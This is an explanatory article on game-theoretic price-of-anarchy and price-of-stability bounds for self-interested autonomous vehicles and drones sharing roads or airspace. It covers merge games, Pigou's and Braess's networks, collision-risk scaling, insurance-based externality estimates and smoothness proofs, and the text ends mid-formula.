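# Price of anarchy bounds and collective safety when self-interested autonomous vehicles share a road or airspace

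## Selfish vehicles, shared risk and the two ratios that measure the loss

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It compares the total cost that self-interested agents incur with the lowest total a planner could achieve for them. Computer scientists introduced it in 1999 to study Internet traffic and soon applied it to roads. In this literature, an agent is any decision-maker, such as a car, an aircraft, or an operator that schedules several of them. Each autonomous vehicle follows a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. Autonomous vehicles closely fit the description of self-interested agents because developers train these policies for each vehicle's own goals, such as a quick and comfortable trip.

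A car that merges from a freeway ramp into a short gap saves the seconds it would have spent waiting for a longer one, but the car behind has to brake and has less room if something else goes wrong. Merging early, at low speed, lets the ramp car find an acceptable gap more often. But it also means a larger speed difference with the freeway traffic, which raises the risk of sudden braking and accidents, according to *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025).

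Recordings from real roads contain many such moments. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) identified 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of a self-driving Waymo car. The median gap was 7.58 metres, against 9.57 metres for 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human drivers in the same traffic. In one case, the gap shrinks from 12 metres to 5 during a 2.5-second lane change because the car cutting in starts to brake. The Waymo car is then 1.1 seconds from hitting it and has to brake to restore the margin. Most cases were milder, with the gap closing at the moment of entry in only 61 of the 706. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of the Waymo cars than ahead of human drivers (9.1% against 14.4%). The study measured neither the time saved nor any crash rate, so it shows that drivers accept short gaps but not how much risk this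 creates.

The merging car saves time, but much of the risk falls on another car. Economists call a cost that one agent's choice imposes on others an externality. A *safety externality* is the expected harm to others that an agent's choice causes and its own objective leaves out. The economist William Vickrey argued in 1968 that driving involves a substantial one. The size of the externality in a merge depends partly on the following car's equipment, which the merging car did not choose. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) models aggressive cut-ins and finds that a follower that anticipates one by 0.3 seconds has an 80% lower probability of collision.

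Some traffic simulators have an explicit setting for how much a driver cares about this. In the lane-change rule of Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, a car changes lane when

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)] > \Delta a_{th}.$$

Each difference is the acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it, for the car itself (*c*), its new follower (*n*) and its old follower (*o*). The "politeness factor" *p* sets how much weight the two followers' differences get, and the threshold on the right prevents changes that gain almost nothing. Suppose the car would gain 1.0 m/s², the new follower would lose 1.5, the old follower would gain 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. The car changes lanes if *p* = 0, because the left side is 1.0, but stays in its lane if *p* = 1, because the left side falls to −0.3.

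*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) describes a driver with *p* = 0 as an egoist, and Treiber and Kesting remark that most other lane-change models amount to *p* = 0. Even the egoist obeys a separate safety rule, which forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a fixed limit. Combined with a car-following model that never crashes, this rule prevents all lane-change crashes in the simulation, a guarantee nobody can give for a trained policy on a real road. In the simulation, *p* therefore affects only how much braking one driver causes another.

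### A merge as a game

The costs to the two cars in a merge can be added if both are measured in seconds. Suppose the ramp car loses 4 seconds if it waits and nothing if it merges now, but merging imposes braking and crash risk on the car behind, whose occupants would give up 6 seconds to avoid them. (These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented.) *Social cost* is the sum of all agents' costs for a given set of choices, so it is 6 if the ramp car merges and 4 if it waits. The ramp car considers only its own cost, which is 0 if it merges and 4 if it waits, so it merges.

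A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Here only the ramp car has a choice, and merging is the only equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Because this example has only one equilibrium, both ratios equal 6/4 = 1.5.

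The two ratios can differ when a game has several equilibria. In a version of the example with a tighter gap, the ramp car runs a serious crash risk too, and the freeway car can choose whether to hold its speed or ease off. Each cell gives the ramp car's cost, then the freeway car's.

| | Freeway car holds speed | Freeway car eases off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp car merges | 9 and 9 (total 18) | 0 and 2 (total 2) |
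| Ramp car waits | 4 and 0 (total 4) | 4 and 2 (total 6) |

If the freeway car eases off, the ramp car does best to merge, and if the ramp car merges, the freeway car does best to ease off. This is an equilibrium, with a total of 2. It is also an equilibrium for the ramp car to wait while the freeway car holds its speed, with a total of 4. The lowest possible total is 2, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

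The price of anarchy is 2 if neither car randomises. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players can randomise their choices. The merge also has a randomised equilibrium, in which the ramp car merges with probability 2/9 and the freeway car holds its speed with probability 4/9. The ramp car's expected cost is then 9 × 4/9 = 4 if it merges, the same as if it waits, and the freeway car's is 9 × 2/9 = 2 if it holds its speed, the same as if it eases off. The expected total is 6, which raises the price of anarchy to 3, and the dangerous cell comes up with probability 8/81, or about one time in ten.

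So a price of anarchy means little unless we know which equilibria it covers. The merge closely resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, gives Chicken as an example of a game whose worst randomised equilibrium is worse than its worst pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises.

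### Pigou's two roads

Most of the theory concerns a simpler kind of game, the *congestion game*, in which each agent picks a set of resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. The resources might be the road segments along a route, or two ramps onto the same freeway. As more cars take the north ramp, the gaps between them shrink and the merge gets worse for everyone there. The cut-in above is not a congestion game, because one particular car endangers the one behind it and the risk depends on their order.

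Congestion games are either atomic or nonatomic. An *atomic* game has finitely many agents, each of whom can noticeably affect the others, as a single car affects the one behind it. A *nonatomic* game has a continuum of agents whose individual effects are negligible, which is a fair approximation of thousands of commuters choosing between two ramps.

The standard example, a model of two roads, is nearly eighty years older than the ratio. The economist Arthur Pigou included it in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou used the model to argue, mistakenly, that industries with diminishing returns needed a tax on output. He was not trying to make a case for road tolls. Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition after other economists objected, but in the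 1950s the model became the starting point for the analysis of traffic congestion.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, work through a two-road network with convenient numbers. One unit of traffic has to get from a start to a destination. The first road always costs 1. The second costs *x* when a share *x* of the traffic uses it. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second is cheaper, so in equilibrium everybody takes the second and pays 1, for a total of 1. For a general split the total is

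$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is smallest at *x* = 1/2. There half the traffic pays 1 and the other half pays 1/2, for a total of 3/4. The ratio is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

No driver is worse off under the even split than at equilibrium, and half are much better off. But the split doesn't last, because each driver on the first road could switch and face about 1/2 instead of 1.

With 1,000 cars and a cost of 1 equal to an hour, the equilibrium takes 1,000 car-hours and the even split takes 750. When all 1,000 cars take the second road, each adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to every trip. That is too little for any one driver to notice, but over 1,000 trips it adds up to an hour, as long as the driver's own journey. In general, if the travel time on a road is $\ell(x)$ at load *x*, a little extra traffic adds $\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$ per unit to the total travel time.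 The first term is the newcomers' own travel time, and the second is the delay they cause to those already there. Selfish drivers consider only the first term. Roughgarden and Tardos show that if drivers had to consider both, their equilibrium would be the optimum, provided that the total travel time on each road is a convex function of its load.

In a nonatomic game of this type, all equilibria have the same total delay, so 4/3 is the price of stability as well as the price of anarchy. It is also the highest ratio possible in any nonatomic network whose delays are linear in the traffic. The example models only delay, not crashes.

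The two ratios also differ when there are few cars. Suppose there are two cars, the first road always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes 1/2 with one car and 1 with two. Both cars on the second road is an equilibrium with a total travel time of 2, since neither gains by switching. One car on each road is also an equilibrium, since the car on the first road would take 1 unit either way. Its total of 3/2 is the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. With ten cars and a second road that takes a tenth of a unit per car on it, the equilibria have nine or ten cars on that road, with totals of 9.1 and 10, and the optimum is 7.5. The price of anarchy is still 4/3, but the price of stability rises to about 1.21 and approaches 4/3 as the number of cars grows.

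### Why a congestion game has a pure equilibrium

In the examples so far one can find the equilibria by inspection. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every atomic congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium, and the proof is short. Write $x_e$ for the number of agents on resource *e* and $c_e(k)$ for what each of them pays when there are *k*. Then define

$$\Phi = \sum_e \big[c_e(1) + c_e(2) + \dots + c_e(x_e)\big].$$

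When one agent moves from resource *e* to resource *f*, the sum for *e* loses its last term, $c_e(x_e)$, which was the agent's cost there, and the sum for *f* gains $c_f(x_f+1)$, which is the agent's new cost. So Φ changes by the same amount as the agent's own cost. (The same holds if the agent swaps several resources at once.) Every move that benefits the agent making it therefore lowers Φ. There are only finitely many arrangements, so such moves must eventually stop, at an arrangement where no agent can gain by moving alone.

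A game with a function that falls whenever an agent lowers its own cost in this way is a *potential game*, and Φ is its potential. Selfish moves lower Φ but may leave the social cost high, because the two are calculated differently. Φ counts the first car on a road as if it were alone, the second as if there were two, and so on, while the social cost counts every car at the full load. With two cars on Pigou's roads, Φ is 3/2 whether both take the second road or they split, but the social cost is 2 when both take the second road and 3/2 when they split.

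The argument holds only if the agents move one at a time. If two cars in a crowded left lane move to an empty right lane at the same moment, neither gains anything, and they can keep switching lanes together forever. Costs must also depend only on the number of users. If a truck adds more to congestion than a motorcycle, and each vehicle has its own delay function, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

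### Where the ratios came from, and what they assume

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the price of anarchy in *Worst-case Equilibria*, where they called it the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou later gave it the better-known name. They had in mind Internet users who share links without a central authority. In their simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, they choose the same link half the time, and the expected load on the busier link is 3/2. A planner would give each agent its own link, reducing the maximum load to 1.

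Their social cost was this expected maximum, whereas most later work uses the sum of all costs. The difference could matter a good deal for safety, since the sum can be low even when one agent bears nearly all the harm.

Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the loss from a lack of coordination. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gave the best-case ratio its present name. It describes the best equilibrium as the best solution that could be proposed to users without any of them wanting to leave it. At the merge, a custom that freeway cars ease off would be such a solution, because it selects the better pure equilibrium and no driver gains by breaking it once others expect it.

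Both ratios rest on the assumption that agents know their own costs and everyone else's. Roughgarden points out that this is false in most auctions, because bidders keep their valuations private. Car companies likewise lack access to each other's objectives. A weaker assumption is that each agent's costs are drawn from a probability distribution that all the agents know. Many bounds still hold in that case if the draws are independent, but there is no general result if they are correlated, as they would be when rain makes every vehicle more cautious at once. A related assumption is that drivers can compare the delays on two routes with perfect precision. Roughgarden and Tardos call this unrealistic and extend part of their analysis to drivers who notice only large differences.

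The agents must also already be at an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou concede that reaching one without coordination is not trivial, and Roughgarden and Tardos interpret theirs as a steady state, like the one daily commuters might settle into at rush hour. A merge is hard to interpret this way, because it is over in seconds and usually involves two vehicles that have never encountered each other.

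In an equilibrium, each agent takes the others' choices as given. That assumption is doubtful if, as Alhuraish and colleagues suggest, drivers cut in closer because they have learned that a Waymo car will give way.

All of this applies to vehicles that are *independently trained*, meaning that separate developers made their policies, each using its own reward function (the score a policy is trained to increase), and the policies never trained together. This excludes two cars from one fleet running the same software, and two policies that a single company trained against each other in one simulator, even if their rewards conflict.

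Suppose one developer trained its ramp policy among simulated freeway cars that ease off, and another trained its freeway policy among simulated ramp cars that wait. Each policy is a best response to the traffic it trained on, but the two belong to different equilibria in the table. When the two cars meet, the ramp car merges and the freeway car holds its speed, for a total cost of 18, nine times the optimum. The price of anarchy of 2 for the pure equilibria does not limit this cost, because the pair of choices is not an equilibrium.

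## How collision risk changes as traffic grows

The price of anarchy is at most 4/3 when delays grow linearly with traffic. Whether a similar bound holds for crashes depends on how each vehicle's risk changes as more vehicles join.

### Counting pairs

Suppose *N* vehicles share a stretch of road or a block of airspace for an hour, and any two of them have a dangerous encounter with probability *p*. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of encounters is

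$$E = p\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

Each vehicle belongs to *N* − 1 of the pairs and can expect *p*(*N* − 1) encounters. The total number of encounters therefore grows roughly with the square of the traffic, while the risk per vehicle grows linearly. If *p* is 0.001, 100 vehicles can expect about 5 encounters in total, and 200 vehicles can expect about 20.

Now suppose that an encounter does average harm *h* to each of the two vehicles. A newcomer that joins *N* others has *pN* encounters on average. It bears *phN* of the harm and the others together bear another *phN*, so a selfish newcomer considers half of the harm it adds. The formula for Pigou's roads gives the same answer, because if $\ell(x) = ax$, then $\ell(x)$ and $x\,\ell'(x)$ both equal *ax*. The share is half only when both vehicles suffer equal harm. If a truck loses 1 whenever the car it hits loses 9, the truck's owner considers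 only a tenth of the total harm.

A driver's decision to drive can add the full damage of a crash even when the other driver is at fault. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, give the example of a car that runs a red light and hits one that had a green light. If either driver had taken the subway, neither car would have been damaged, so each driver's decision to drive added the damage to both cars. Courts can only divide that damage between the two drivers, which may give them a good incentive to drive carefully but makes driving too cheap.

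Some crashes involve one vehicle and some involve three or more. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic write a driver's expected accident cost as

$$r = c_1 + c_2 D + c_3 D^2,$$

where *D* is the traffic density, the $c_1$ term covers solo crashes, the $c_2$ term two-vehicle crashes and the $c_3$ term three-vehicle crashes. The cost that the driver imposes on others is $c_2 D + 2c_3 D^2$. That is nothing for solo crashes, the driver's own expected cost for two-vehicle crashes, and twice that for three-vehicle crashes.

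All of this requires *p* to stay the same as traffic grows. For the two-vehicle term, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic assume that two cars in the same place are equally likely to crash at any density, and that drivers decide independently where to drive. The second assumption fits a routing game poorly, because its drivers choose roads based on where others are.

### Aircraft as a gas

Air traffic researchers call the same formula a *gas model* because it treats aircraft like gas molecules that occasionally collide. They usually use it to count conflicts, which are predictions that two aircraft will come closer than the required separation within a set look-ahead time. In *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models*, Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues (2018) use a separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and look 5 minutes ahead.

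In their model, *p* is the volume that one aircraft sweeps relative to another within the look-ahead time, divided by the volume *B* of the whole airspace:

$$p = \frac{4 S_h S_v \bar V_h t + \pi S_h^2 \bar V_v t}{B}.$$

Here $S_h$ and $S_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separation, *t* is the look-ahead time, and $\bar V_h$ and $\bar V_v$ are the average horizontal and vertical speeds of one aircraft relative to another. The first term describes a box $2S_h$ wide and $2S_v$ high, and the second describes a cylinder of radius $S_h$ for aircraft that climb or descend past each other. If all aircraft fly at speed *V* in random directions, $\bar V_h$ is 4*V*/π, or 509 knots for aircraft flying at 400 knots. In a block of airspace 400 nautical miles square and 11,700 feet high, *p* is then about 0.0006. A hundred aircraft would have about 3 conflicts at any moment, and two hundred would have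 about 12.

The derivation assumes equal speeds and an even spread of headings, altitudes and positions. Sunil and colleagues broke these four assumptions one at a time, simulating roughly 200,000 flights or more for each. When all four held, the number of simulated conflicts was within 2.4% of the formula's prediction. Unequal speeds with the same average hardly changed the number of conflicts. Narrower ranges of headings reduced conflicts to about 80% of the prediction, because aircraft flying in similar directions approach each other slowly. Bunching at popular altitudes raised them to between 1.4 and 1.6 times the prediction, and a crowded patch 40 nautical miles in radius raised them to 2.1 times.

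In each experiment, conflicts still grew with the number of pairs, and only *p* changed. That is less reassuring in a game, where the agents' own choices cause the bunching. If every operator wants the altitude that burns the least fuel, *p* may rise with *N*.

The number of conflicts can also vary with the square of the traffic flow when aircraft follow fixed routes instead of moving like a gas. *Analytical Models of Perceived Air Traffic Control Conflicts* derives this relationship for both crossing and overtaking aircraft. The layout of the routes also matters. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, calculate upper bounds on losses of separation in hexagonal cells of airspace. Intermediate layouts did better than layouts that concentrated traffic on a few routes or spread it over many.

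Collisions also grow with the square of the traffic if a constant share of close passes end in a collision. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) treats that share as roughly constant in its drone simulations, where a close pass is under 42.5 metres and a collision is under 3 metres. The share may not be constant in a crowded sky, where a drone has less room to dodge. *Congestion-Aware Path Re-routing Strategy for Dense Urban Airspace* (Mohammed Abdul, Menon and Ghose, 2024) cites earlier work in which drones could no longer avoid one neighbour without hitting another once demand passed a critical level.

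### Avoidance that causes more conflicts

The gas model describes aircraft that ignore each other. Real aircraft turn or change speed to avoid a conflict, and the manoeuvre can put them in the path of a third aircraft. Jardin (2004) showed that this may set off a chain reaction that increases the number of conflicts for everyone. To measure the effect, Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, simulated the same traffic with and without avoidance manoeuvres. They ran 600 simulations with 25 to 1,000 aircraft in an area 500 nautical miles square.

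In their model, avoidance adds a fraction ρ/(ρ_max − ρ) to the original number of conflicts, where ρ is the traffic density and ρ_max is a theoretical maximum. It therefore doubles the number of conflicts at half the maximum density and multiplies it by five at four-fifths. The original conflicts per aircraft were already proportional to density, so the conflicts per aircraft with avoidance grow as

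$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho/\rho_{max}}.$$

This is almost linear in thin traffic and rises without limit as traffic nears the maximum. The model predicted the maximum well in two of three set-ups, but when the researchers doubled the required separation, its prediction was almost 53% too low. In those runs the manoeuvres pushed aircraft out of the simulated area, where the program deleted them, which cut the chains short.

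The curve does not count crashes, because each manoeuvre is meant to prevent a loss of separation. But manoeuvres use extra energy. In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated 10 to 60 electric air taxis in a circular sector with a radius of 10 nautical miles. The median extra energy for avoidance was below 1.5% at every density, but at the highest densities some flights that had long conflicts with several aircraft needed up to 44% more energy.

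Drone operators can also separate their flights before take-off, by filing plans that do not overlap. There is some disagreement about how well this works as traffic grows. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, suppose that one flight in *x* departs from its plan, and calculate that any given flight's plan is then invalid with a probability of about 1/(2*x*). For *m* flights an hour, they put the probability that the separation is effective at

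$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2x}\right)^{m(m-1)}.$$

If one flight in 1,000 strays, the probability that all plans are valid is 96% for 10 flights and 29% for 50. However, the exponent treats pairs of flights as independent, even though one stray flight invalidates all of its pairs at once. If flights stray independently, the probability that all 50 plans are valid is (1 − 1/2*x*) to the power of 50, or about 98%.

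In simulations, Evans and colleagues found that the safety benefit of separating plans stayed roughly constant as density rose. If that means a constant percentage reduction in risk, the square law still holds with a smaller *p*. The benefit did depend on how many operators took part, which is expected because when half of the flights take part, only about a quarter of the pairs consist of two participants.

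### What insurance costs show about roads

Comparing busy roads with quiet ones can make traffic look less dangerous than it is, because busy roads are often better built and drivers may prefer safe roads. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic instead followed each US state from 1987 to 1995 and estimated how its insurance costs changed when its traffic density changed. They controlled for nationwide trends, lasting differences between states, and other influences such as hospital costs, alcohol consumption and snow. Insurance costs are a useful measure because they reflect both the number of crashes and their severity.

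By one study's estimates, a typical additional driver in California raised other drivers' insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. These figures also appear in the version of the study published in 2006. In North Dakota, which has little traffic, one estimate was $10, with a standard error of $41.

The average Californian driver paid $744 for insurance in 1996, and the estimates of the cost a driver imposes on others are 2.3 and 4.4 times that amount. If every crash involved only one or two cars, the cost to others could not exceed the premium, because a driver would impose no more than he or she bears. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic point out that the average crash involves nearly three drivers, which would explain a factor of about two.

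The lower estimate comes from a model in which risk is linear in density. Its standard error is $817, so it is compatible with the pairwise prediction. It also relies on a correction for errors in the mileage data that roughly tripled the estimated effect of density. The higher estimate, with a standard error of $1,068, is harder to explain by pairwise collisions alone. It comes from the model the two economists prefer, in which the square of density has a significant effect. So risk probably rises faster than linearly in the busiest states, but how much faster is uncertain. Both estimates are for human drivers three decades ago and exclude uninsured losses and the delays that crashes cause.

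Later research suggests that collision risk depends on vehicle type and driving behavior as well as the amount of traffic. *Heterogeneity of the Accident Externality from Driving*, which uses insurance claims, finds a rise of $1.8 per vehicle per month when speeding tickets increase by 1,000 a month. In *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu find that an additional truck increases the risk of truck accidents, and increases the risk of collisions between two cars at an even higher rate. They attribute 2% of all car-on-car collisions to trucks. One truck driving in a zip code for a year adds $0.48 to the annual premium of each new customer there.

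### Why a fleet's crash rate is a different quantity

Those car-on-car collisions would not appear in any truck's crash record. The same problem arises with driverless fleets, whose operators compare their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Counts of injured pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other cars help measure harm to other road users. If a fleet injures fewer of these people per mile than the human drivers it replaces, other road users are safer in that respect.

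But a low crash rate per mile does not measure a vehicle's externality, which is the change in everyone else's expected harm when the vehicle joins the road. The externality includes crashes in which the vehicle is never hit, such as a rear-end collision two cars back after a driverless car brakes for a car cutting in. It could also include crashes that a cautious car prevents by slowing the traffic behind it. Counting only crashes that were the driverless car's fault would make the measure worse by leaving out cases like the driver with the green light.

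### When more traffic makes each trip safer

Risk per vehicle can also fall as traffic grows. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic cite Belmont's 1953 comparison of freeways, in which accidents per vehicle-mile rose linearly up to 650 vehicles an hour and then declined. They calculate that 650 vehicles per lane per hour equals nearly 6 million a year, well above the average in even the busiest state. But state averages include nights and empty country roads, so a decline on crowded freeways at rush hour could easily go unnoticed in their data.

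Crashes may also do less damage in dense traffic because cars move more slowly, and a car at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. If crashes per car doubled while the average harm per crash fell to a quarter, each car's expected harm would halve. The evidence that crashes are less severe in dense traffic is weak. When Edlin and Karaca-Mandic separated crash frequency from severity, crashes seemed to become more frequent with density but not consistently more or less severe, and neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

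Where the risk per vehicle falls as traffic grows, $x\,\ell'(x)$ is negative and an additional vehicle makes the others safer. It also delays them, so their total cost may still rise.

Cyclists and pedestrians show a similar pattern, known as *safety in numbers*. Peter Jacobsen estimated in 2003 that the number of cyclists or pedestrians hit by motor vehicles grows with roughly the 0.4 power of the amount of cycling or walking. At that rate, if cycling doubles, injuries rise by 32% but the risk per cyclist falls by 34%. One explanation is that drivers who often meet cyclists look out for them, which lowers *p* as *N* rises. Another is that people cycle more where it is already safe, in which case extra cyclists would not protect anyone. Even if the first explanation is right for human drivers, a trained driving policy would not adapt this way unless its developer retrained it or had designed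 it to.

The worst-case ratio depends on which of these shapes applies.

| Risk per vehicle as traffic grows | Mechanism | Class of cost function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | Solo crashes | Constant |
| Rises linearly | Encounters between pairs, with fixed *p* | Linear, plus a constant for solo crashes |
| Rises with the square of density | Crashes that need three vehicles in one place | Polynomial of degree 2 |
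| Rises without limit near a maximum density | Avoidance manoeuvres that cause further conflicts (counts conflicts, not crashes) | Unbounded at a finite capacity |
| Falls, or rises and then falls | Slower traffic, safety in numbers | Decreasing over some range |
| Depends on which vehicles are present | Trucks among cars | Not a function of the number of vehicles alone |

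## Bounds on the worst and the best equilibrium in congestion games

A bound on the price of anarchy covers a whole class of games, such as all road networks whose delays grow linearly with traffic. An analyst can therefore apply it to a particular network without finding that network's equilibria. Many of these bounds follow from a single inequality.

### The smoothness inequality

Let $a$ be a set of choices, one per agent, and let $a^*$ be another. Agent *i* pays $C_i(a)$, and the social cost $C(a)$ is the sum over all agents. If agent *i* alone switched to its choice in $a^*$, it would pay $C_i(a^*_i, a_{-i})$. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, defined a game as *smooth* if there are constants λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that

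$$\sum_i C_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \mu\,C(a)$$

for every $a$ and $a^*$. The left side adds up one hypothetical switch per agent, and in each of them everybody else stays put.

Now let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the optimum. Then

$$\begin{aligned} C(a) &= \sum_i C_i(a) \\ &\le \sum_i C_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \\ &\le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \mu\,C(a). \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of social cost, the second holds because no agent gains by switching alone, and the third is smoothness. Subtracting $\mu\,C(a)$ from both ends and dividing gives

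$$\frac{C(a)}{C(a^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}.$$

The same three lines hold for expected costs if agents randomise, so the bound also covers randomised equilibria. In the merge game, randomising raised the price of anarchy from 2 to 3, so any smoothness bound for that game must be at least 3. The bound also extends to some agents that keep learning and never settle.

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the first line fails, and the argument does not apply, if the agents' own costs add up to less than the social cost for even one set of choices. That could easily happen with crashes. Pedestrians are not agents in a routing game, so if the social cost includes their injuries, the agents' costs fall short of it. They also fall short if a developer's reward function puts too small a penalty on a crash.

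### Linear costs with many drivers

In a nonatomic game, a driver who switches to another road finds the same traffic there as before. Suppose a road carries *x* at equilibrium and *y* in the optimum, and costs $c(x) = sx + t$, where *t* is the cost of the empty road. If each driver switches alone to his or her optimal route, this road contributes $y\,c(x)$ to the left side of the smoothness inequality, and

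$$y\,c(x) = y\,c(y) + s\,y(x-y) \le y\,c(y) + \tfrac14 s x^2 \le y\,c(y) + \tfrac14 x\,c(x).$$

The middle step holds because $y(x-y)$ is largest at $y = x/2$, where it equals $x^2/4$. Summing over all roads gives $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$, so the bound is $\lambda/(1-\mu) = 1/(1 - 1/4) = 4/3$.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove the same result with a picture of the cost line and a box with sides *x* and *c*(*x*). The term $y\,(c(x)-c(y))$ is the area of a rectangle that fits between the line and the top of the box. This rectangle fills at most half of the triangle above the line, and the triangle fills at most half of the box.

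Pigou's two roads give a ratio of exactly 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos describe another network with the same ratio, known as Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. One unit of traffic can take either of two routes, each made of one road whose travel time equals its load and one that always takes 1. Half the traffic takes each route, and every trip takes 3/2. A shortcut with zero travel time is then added between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets drivers use both load-dependent roads and avoid both fixed-time roads. Everyone takes the shortcut and every trip takes 2, but no driver gains by switching back because either old route would also take 2. The optimum is still 3/2, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3.

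### Linear costs with few agents

When there are only a few cars, a car that switches adds itself to the load and pays $c(x+1)$. If each road costs its load, smoothness with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 requires

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2$$

for all non-negative whole numbers *x* and *y*. Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side turns this into $x^2 - 3xy + 5y^2 - 3y \ge 0$. For *y* = 0 the left side is $x^2$. For *y* = 1 it is $(x-1)(x-2)$, which is never negative for whole numbers, although it would be −1/4 at *x* = 1.5. For *y* of 2 or more, its lowest value over all *x* is $\tfrac{11}{4}y^2 - 3y$, which is positive. A slope or a fixed cost on each road does not disturb the inequality, so the bound is 5/3 ÷ 2/3 = 5/2.

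Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis report in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* that 5/2 is also the worst case for randomised equilibria. They cite a bound of about 2.618 for linear games in which some agents weigh more than others, as a truck might.

Three agents and six resources are enough to reach a price of anarchy of 5/2. Call the resources $g_0, g_1, g_2$ and $h_0, h_1, h_2$, and let the cost of using each one equal the number of agents using it. Agent $i$ can take a short route, $\{g_i, h_i\}$, or a long one, $\{g_{i+1}, h_{i+1}, h_{i+2}\}$, with the numbering wrapping around after 2. If all three agents take their short routes, every resource has one user, so each agent has a cost of 2 and the total is 6.

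If all three take their long routes, each *g* has one user and each *h* has two, so every agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that switched alone to its short route would be the second user of its *g* and the third user of its *h*, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. No agent gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 15, and the ratio is 15/6 = 5/2. The short routes are also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone to its long route would have a cost of 6 instead of 2, so the price of stability of this game is 1.

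The ratio becomes infinite if the example is changed to model collisions. When a road's cost equals its load, a lone vehicle has a cost of 1 even though it has nothing to collide with. A pairwise collision cost is instead proportional to *N* − 1 for each of the *N* vehicles on a road. If each of the six resources has cost *N* − 1, every agent's cost is zero when all take their short routes. When all take their long routes, each agent's cost is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and an agent that switched alone would have a cost of 1 + 2 = 3. The bad equilibrium is now strict, meaning that any agent that switches alone increases its own cost, and the ratio is infinite because the optimum is zero.

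The 5/2 bound holds again if each road also has a fixed cost at least as large as the harm from one encounter. If the fixed cost is a tenth of that harm, the ratio in the three-agent game is 11.5. With thousands of vehicles per road, the difference between *N* and *N* − 1 is negligible, and the 4/3 bound applies to pairwise risk without a minimum fixed cost.

### Steeper costs

Crashes that need three vehicles in one place make each vehicle's risk grow with the square of the density, and the bounds rise with the degree of the polynomial. For nonatomic games, Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that the worst ratio for polynomials of degree *p* with non-negative coefficients is

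$$\frac{1}{1 - p\,(p+1)^{-(p+1)/p}}.$$

Pigou's network reaches this bound when the travel time on the second road is $x^p$ instead of *x*. All traffic still takes that road at equilibrium, for a total travel time of 1. In the optimum, a share $(p+1)^{-1/p}$ takes it. For *p* = 4, that share is about 67% and the total falls to 0.465. Two parallel roads can therefore have as high a price of anarchy as any network. In atomic games, however, some networks have a higher price of anarchy than any set of parallel roads.

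The atomic formula of Christodoulou and colleagues is messier. Let *z* be the largest whole number with $z^{p+1} < (z+1)^p$. For exact equilibria the worst ratio is then

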